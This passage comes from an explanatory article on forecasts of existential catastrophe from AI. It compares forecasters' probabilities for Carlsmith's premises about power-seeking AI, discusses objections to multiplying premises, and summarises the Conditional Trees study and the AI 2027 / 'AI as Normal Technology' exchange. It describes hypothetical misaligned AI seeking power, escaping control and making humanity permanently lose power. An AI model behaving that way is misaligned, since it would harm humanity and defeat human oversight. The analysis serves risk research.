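\text{share}_i = \frac{\ln(a_i / b_i)}{\ln(P_A / P_B)} .
$$

The first premise therefore accounts for ln(65/30) / ln(74), or 18%, of the gap between Lifland and Garfinkel. A premise's share is negative when the person with the lower overall probability gave that premise the higher probability.

| Premise | Lifland and Garfinkel | Lifland and Wallace | Lifland and Thorstad | Carlsmith and superforecasters |
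|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible by 2070 | 18% | 64% | −1% | −6% |
| 2. Incentives | 3% | 4% | 11% | −4% |
| 3. Hard to align | 37% | 31% | 47% | −12% |
| 4. $1 trillion damage | 14% | −2% | 8% | 30% |
| 5. Loss of power | 23% | 2% | 36% | 65% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 5% | – | 0% | 27% |
| **Ratio between totals** | **74** | **18** | **1.4 million** | **25** |

Alignment difficulty is the largest source of disagreement between Lifland and Garfinkel. Garfinkel thought it plausible that developers could simply select for systems that don't seek power. Premises 4 and 5, which together cover the scale of failures and people's ability to stop them, account for a little over another third of the gap. If Garfinkel had adopted Lifland's 65% for feasibility, his estimate would have risen from 0.4% to 0.9%, and Lifland's would still have been 34 times as high.

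For Wallace, by contrast, doubt that capable systems will be feasible by 2070 accounts for nearly two-thirds of the gap on the five premises he answered. If such systems are feasible, his answers imply a 17% chance that humanity permanently loses power, compared with 1.8% for Garfinkel. Wallace's total is low, like Garfinkel's, but mainly because he expects such systems late. A deadline well after 2070 could bring his total much closer to Lifland's.

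The superforecasters and Carlsmith disagree mostly about whether a failure that caused trillion-dollar damage would lead to humanity permanently losing power. Multiplying the superforecasters' medians for the first three premises gives a 42% chance that people can build capable systems, have strong reasons to do so, and find safe ones much harder to build. Carlsmith's answers give 21%. Their estimates for trillion-dollar damage are fairly close, at 10% for the superforecasters and 14% for Carlsmith. But the superforecasters' numbers imply only a 0.5% chance that humanity permanently loses power, compared with Carlsmith's 5.4%.

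The last premise accounts for another 27% of that gap, but it is partly an ethical question, so two forecasters could agree on everything that will happen and still give it different probabilities. Carlsmith notes that someone who expects AI systems to create a good future would consider humanity's loss of power less bad.

The shares for the superforecasters are rougher than those for individuals, because multiplying their median answers for each step gives 0.2%, while their median answer for the whole argument was 1%. The two figures can differ, since someone with a low answer at one step may have a high answer at another. If we compare the overall estimates, Carlsmith's is only about five times the superforecasters', and the premises no longer account for the gap exactly.

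The superforecasters' doubts about AI's capabilities may also have affected the probabilities they gave the later premises. The first premise requires AI to beat the best humans only at some important tasks. The superforecasters gave this an 80% chance by 2070, but gave AGI only 40%. They may have pictured a narrow system that excels at those tasks but is too weak to overpower humanity. If so, the first premise's share of the gap understates how much beliefs about capability matter.

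The superforecasters' answers to two further questions limit how much of the gap could be explained by doubt that AGI will arrive. Assuming AGI by 2070, they put the chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 at 6%. If they saw no such risk without AGI by 2070, their overall estimate for 2200 would be about 2.4%. Becoming certain of AGI by 2070 would then raise that estimate to 6%, two and a half times as high.

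### Objections to multiplying premises

Multiplying many probabilities can produce a number that is far too low, an error that some critics call the multiple-stage fallacy. One cause is that people find it hard to imagine that all the earlier premises have come true. Suppose the world is equally likely to turn out careless or careful about AI. Each of three harmful steps has a 90% chance in the careless world and a 10% chance in the careful one. Considered alone, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying these gives 12.5%. The correct answer is

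$$
0.5 \times 0.9^3 + 0.5 \times 0.1^3 \approx 36.5\% .
$$

If the first step happens, the world is probably a careless one, so the second step has an 82% chance. A forecaster who still answers 50% has ignored this evidence. The error would matter a lot for the superforecasters, because their low totals come from the last three premises. A forecaster estimating premise 5 should assume that AI systems seeking power have already caused a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith thought that things would be "looking dire" by then.

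The number of premises can also affect the result. If people won't give any premise more than 90%, six premises can't yield more than 53%, and twelve can't yield more than 28%. Carlsmith checked for this by reducing the argument to three premises, which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product was again about 5%. He didn't consider this a strong check, because he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises and had tried to keep his numbers consistent.

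He also replied that a short argument can hide how many things have to go wrong, and that some events do require many conditions. Finding a bias in one method doesn't show that a direct guess would be better. Still, the choice of method can matter a lot. Kokotajlo's answers multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%.

A catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false. Somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity despite having little incentive to, or a system without all three properties might seek power. Carlsmith accepted that his product is therefore a lower bound. He thought these routes might add a percentage point or two, and said he would feel much less worried if he learned one of the premises was false. He also left out catastrophes in which people use AI to harm others. Lifland's estimate rose from 30% to about 35–40% when he included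 every kind of existential catastrophe involving AI.

In Carlsmith's argument, humanity is safe if any one premise fails. Soares objected that survival requires many things to go right. If survival takes five successes, each with an 80% chance given the earlier ones, humanity has only a 33% chance of surviving. Carlsmith also wrote versions of his argument about avoiding catastrophe, and estimated about a 95% chance of success. But these versions still assume that one failed premise is enough to avoid catastrophe, so they test only how the wording affects the estimate.

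The estimates may also be too high. The argument describes one very specific future, and Carlsmith suspects that such detailed visions usually turn out wrong. He also notes that his friends and colleagues are unusually likely to worry about AI. His own best guess moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. On a logarithmic scale, that tenfold range is more than half of the gap between Lifland's and Garfinkel's estimates, so small differences between the shares in the table mean little.

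### Which future events would change people's minds

Another way to find the source of the gap is to ask people which events would change their risk estimates. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, asking each for plausible events that would greatly change their estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions, of which 44 concerned AI capability or investment, 25 alignment, 25 harm caused by AI, and 29 society, politics or the economy. Many questions fell into more than one category.

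Eight skeptical superforecasters and eleven concerned experts then rated a shortlist of these questions, along with some popular questions from forecasting sites. The average estimate of extinction from AI was 0.25% among the superforecasters and 16.8% among the experts. McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by how much its answer could be expected to change a person's estimate, as a percentage of the highest possible score. The table also gives the average factor by which the event would multiply the person's estimate.

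| Event | Superforecasters: score | Superforecasters: factor | Experts: score | Experts: factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the global response is ineffective, by 2050 | 6.34% | 23 | – | – |
| AI systems block many people's access to money, voting, travel or the internet, by 2030 | 3.55% | 13 | 1.26% | 1.9 |
| Developers shut down a costly AI system that sought power, by 2050 | 1.59% | 2.4 | 3.00% | 1.4 |
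| High spending on AI, with alignment hard and politicians inattentive, by 2070 | 0.54% | 1.3 | 10.19% | 4.2 |
| No AGI that also appears to be aligned, by 2070 | 0.37% | 0.8 | 14.71% | 1.5 |
| Human-machine intelligence parity, before 2040 | 0.14% | 1.0 | 4.19% | 1.4 |

Parity is the only one of these events that concerns AI capability alone. The experts ranked it third, while the superforecasters ranked it near the bottom. The superforecasters gave it a 53% chance on average, but learning that it had happened would barely change their estimates of extinction risk. This fits their answers to Carlsmith's premises, where they accepted that AI would become capable but doubted that its failures would be irreversible.

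None of the superforecasters' five highest-scoring events was simply a gain in AI capability either. Rapid growth in AI revenue came third, and expert agreement that extinction-level pathogens will be feasible came fifth. The superforecasters were most interested in actual harm, while the experts cared more about alignment. The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar contrast in the 2023 exchange, but all eight superforecasters had taken part in that exchange, so the two findings are not independent.

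The parity result may also depend on how parity was defined, since the definition was the Metaculus question that Narayanan and Kapoor criticized for relying on exams. A superforecaster who is not worried by exam results might still become much more worried about a system that could run a company or an army.

The question about AGI that appears to be aligned shows that the two groups can interpret the same event differently. The answer would be yes if the world had either only misaligned AGI or no AGI at all. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters thought mainly of a world without AGI, since a yes would lower their risk estimates by a fifth. It would raise the experts' estimates by half.

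These rankings are tentative. Each expert answered only three or six of the questions, and none of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant within either group. The event in which AI systems restrict people's access to money or voting scored high largely because of one superforecaster, whose risk estimate would rise from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk were not very stable either. In a later survey, two of the seven who took part had raised theirs about fourfold, which lifted the group's average to 0.94%.

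### The exchange between AI 2027 and "AI as Normal Technology"

In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who had helped write *AI 2027*, published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with Narayanan and Kapoor. The article grew out of a two-day workshop in July, where participants from both sides looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. In it, the two sides agreed that AI would probably match or beat expert humans on most existing benchmarks within a few years, but might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029.

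The two sides also agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that AI systems are likely to remain misaligned in ways that tests don't always detect, and that current systems should not control critical infrastructure. Both wanted independent audits and more technical expertise in government. Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism about AI therefore doesn't come from thinking that present systems are safe, and the AI 2027 team can be alarmed without thinking that those systems are already close to human.

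They disagreed about when to expect "strong AGI", which they defined as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect it anytime soon, and thought people would outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Both sides accepted that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived within the next decade. According to Asterisk, Narayanan and Kapoor's view "has failed and/or is no longer useful" in such a world.

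This makes their dispute largely one about what AI will be able to do, and when. That question is hard to separate from the speed of adoption, because Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a laboratory can produce strong AGI just by building larger models. They think it will take repeated feedback from use in the real world, which limits the pace of progress. If they are right, slow adoption delays the capability itself as well as its effects. The AI 2027 team expects progress to accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research, and most of that research can happen inside a company before its customers have adopted anything.

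A separate disagreement remains about how to control AI. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on several methods and treat alignment as one useful addition. The AI 2027 team accepts this approach for weaker systems but expects the other methods to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. The AI Futures Project made the same distinction in its earlier reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. Of the six theses it disputed, two concern limits on AI's progress or eventual ability, two concern slow adoption and control without alignment, and two concern how far policy should prepare for speculative or distant risks.

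Neither side put probabilities on these steps in the article, so we can't calculate how much of this gap each step accounts for, the way we can for Lifland and Garfinkel. But Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts start earlier in the argument than the superforecasters'. The superforecasters mostly accepted that AI would become powerful enough to meet Carlsmith's first premise and expected people to contain the damage, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that strong AGI will come soon.

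Both sides expected benchmark scores to rise, so high scores alone can't show which side is right. Automated AI research would be a better test. Narayanan and Kapoor think a shortage of real-world data could hold it back, but Asterisk quotes them as saying that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.
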